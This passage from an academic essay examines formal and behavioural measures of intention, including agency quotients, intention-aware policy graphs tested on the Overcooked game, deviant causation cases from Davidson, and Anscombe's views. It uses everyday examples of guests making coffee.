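A high quotient also does not distinguish an intended result from a side effect. Suppose that grinding beans wakes the host nine times in ten, and that he would otherwise wake one time in ten. Ruth and Nora both choose the action most likely to wake him, so both get a quotient of 1, with a scope of agency of 0.8. By the thresholds in the thesis, Ruth's behaviour is evidence that she intends to wake him. Adding a scenario with a tin of ground coffee on the table would help, because Ruth would then leave the grinder alone and get a quotient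 of 0, while Nora would still get 1. Varying the host's bedtime or the thickness of the walls would not distinguish Ruth from Nora.

False beliefs cause the opposite error. If Ruth wants tea, has time to open only one cupboard and opens the left one because she wrongly believes the tea is there, her quotient for finding tea is 0. Cano Córdoba accepts quotients below 1 to allow for agents with slightly inaccurate models of their surroundings, but no threshold could allow for Ruth's mistake. An observer needs to know what she believed, and the quotient has no variable for belief.

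### Intention as the chance of getting there

Calculating the quotient requires the agent's policy and a model of its environment. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded behaviour alone. A person first chooses a simplified description of the possible states. A program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and what state follows. These counts give a graph with a probability P(s′, a | s) on each arrow.

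The person also proposes possible desires. Each desire d consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there, such as using the serving counter while holding soup. The agent's intention to fulfil d from state s is the total probability of all paths that lead to it:

I_d(s) = Σ_p P(a_d | last state of p) · P(p)

Here p is a path from s to a state where the agent can fulfil d, with d not fulfilled earlier on the path, a_d is the action that fulfils it, and P(p) is the product of the probabilities along the path. Suppose a cook holding an onion goes straight to the pot with probability 0.8. Otherwise she stops at the counter, and half the time she goes on to the pot from there. At the pot, she adds the onion with probability 0.9. Her intention to add it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.81. The program attributes an intention only when this number reaches a chosen threshold.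 A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 games and proposed desires to start cooking, add onions and serve soup. With a threshold of 0.5, the graph attributed an intention to one trained player 77% of the time, and gave a 91% chance that the player would fulfil it. In another kitchen, players who specialised in serving soup were attributed intentions only about 15% of the time. A player that acted at random was also likely to fulfil its attributed intentions, but it was attributed an intention less than 0.1% of the time. The chance of fulfilment therefore means little unless the attributions also cover much of the player's behaviour.

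In one recorded game, the method found no intention for about 80 steps. The player was stuck because its partner had not passed it a plate. A person watching might say that the player still intended to serve soup and was waiting. But in the graph, the intention disappears when the chance of success falls, because the method uses one number for both. The measure also has the same problem with side effects as the quotient. If someone lists "wake the host" as a possible desire, Ruth gets a high score for it every time she heads for the grinder.

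### When belief and desire cause the act by the wrong route

In Davidson's well-known example of what philosophers call deviant causation, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and he lets go. His belief and desire caused him to let go and would have justified doing so, but he did not let go intentionally.

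A network with arrows from belief and desire to action can predict that the climber lets go, but it cannot represent how his belief and desire cause him to do so. Adding an intention variable helps only if he has not yet decided to let go. He might have decided to let go in a minute's time, then let go sooner because the decision unnerved him.

In a similar case discussed by Ward and colleagues, Louis plans to kill his uncle, but on the drive to his uncle's house he becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Their definition correctly implies that Louis did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle. The climber, however, knows what will happen if he lets go. If the other man were certain to fall anyway, holding on would be no better for the climber, so the definition implies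 that he intends the fall. It can avoid this result only if letting go was not a decision, which is the point in dispute. The behavioural test has the same problem, because if the climber knew that the danger would soon be over whatever he did, he might calm down and keep his grip, which would look like evidence of intention.

A modeller can add two variables between the climber's state of mind and his hands, one for choosing to let go and one for nervousness. The network then has a separate path for each explanation. To find out which path produced the act, an observer could ask what would have happened if the climber's hands had been steady. The observer could also ask what would have happened if the climber had needed to open a clip to release the other man. A climber who had chosen to let go would open the clip, but trembling hands would only loosen his grip on the rope.

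These tests handle the climber, but the same problem can occur later in the causal path. Suppose he chooses to let go, and the shock of having chosen makes his hands open before he carries out the choice. The network would need another variable to separate the shock from the signal to his hands. Adding variables in this way handles the cases the modeller has thought of, but it doesn't give a general account of what makes a causal path the right one.

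### One act under several descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe holds that an act is intentional under some descriptions and not others. When Ruth switches on the grinder, her act can be described as making coffee or as waking the host, but it is intentional only under the first description. The action variable has the same value under both.

If the descriptions refer to different results, the modeller can give each result its own variable and apply the guarantee test to each. This works for the coffee and the noise, but not when the descriptions refer to the same event. Suppose Ruth takes the last paper filter from the drawer. Nobody can guarantee that she takes the last filter without also guaranteeing that she takes a filter. The host could instead put more filters in the drawer, so that taking one no longer means taking the last. If she still takes one, using up his supply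 was probably not her aim.

He also has to represent what she believed. If she did not know that it was the last filter, she did not take the last filter intentionally, whatever the test's result. The beliefs he represents must therefore include the descriptions under which she thinks of things, as well as where she thinks they are. Louis's model needs separate variables for his uncle and the pedestrian, even though they are the same man. A modeller can add such variables one at a time, but an act has indefinitely many descriptions, and the network does not show which ones matter.

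Anscombe also holds that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. The network partly allows for this, because Ruth's new belief depends directly on her last action, whether or not she saw herself perform it. But in the network she also knows about her slips at once and without observation, such as when she means to open the right-hand cupboard and her hand goes to the left one.

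A modeller could add a variable for what Ruth thinks she is doing and make it depend on her intention instead of her observations. To test this, the host could secretly unplug the grinder and ask through the door what she is doing as she presses the switch. She should answer that she is grinding coffee. The network can show that what Ruth does differs from what she thinks she is doing, but not which of the two is mistaken. If she means to take the coffee but picks up the tea, Anscombe would say the mistake is in what she did, not in what she thought she was doing.

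### Intentional action without goals

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, try to avoid these questions by leaving mental states out altogether. Anscombe had suggested that an action is intentional if it makes sense, in a certain way, to ask the agent why she did it. They propose asking how the action relates to the agent's surroundings and to her earlier actions. Drawing on neuroscience, they choose five features and measure each in terms of information:

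| Feature | What the observer measures | Expected for intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | How uncertain the next action is, given the present events: H(Aₜ₊₁ given Eₜ) | fairly high |
| Control | How strongly events pointed away from the action the agent took | several such events |
| Memory | How much past actions reveal about the next one | high |
| Endogeny | How much any single event reveals about the next action, given the last action | close to zero |
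| Complexity | How much events reveal together beyond what they reveal separately | high |

For control, they compare the probability of action α given event e with its ordinary probability:

i(α; e) = log₂(P(α given e) / P(α))

A negative value means the event made the action less likely. Suppose Ruth makes coffee on half of all mornings, but on only an eighth of the mornings when the phone is ringing. If she makes it while the phone rings, i = log₂(0.125/0.5) = −2, which adds two bits to her score for resisting distraction.

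To illustrate complexity, suppose the host asks for coffee or tea with equal probability and places the two drinks at random in two cupboards with glass doors, one in each. Ruth opens the cupboard with the drink he asked for. Neither his request nor the position of the coffee predicts on its own which door she opens, but together they determine it. The complexity is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two doors.

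This example also shows a tension between the features. Once an observer knows the request and the position, nothing remains uncertain, so the conflict is zero. If both measures use the same events, conflict and the information those events provide must add up to the action's total uncertainty, so an agent who responds perfectly to her circumstances cannot also score well on conflict. Pandžić and colleagues ask only for the right combination of scores and treat intentional action as a matter of degree, but they do not say how to weigh the features against each other.

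No single feature is enough. Someone who chooses by throwing a die, for example, scores high on conflict but not on memory or complexity. Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested the measures on data. They predict that agents which plan with a model of the world will score highest on control, memory, endogeny and complexity, while purely random agents will show no control and score low on the other three. The endogeny prediction for random agents conflicts with their formula, because no event helps predict a random agent's next action, so such an agent fully meets the condition for endogeny.

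The measures, by design, do not identify an agent's aim. If Ruth and Nora grind coffee on the same mornings in the same circumstances, all five scores are the same for both. The scores could at most show that each guest acted intentionally, so the host would still not know which of them had meant to wake him.
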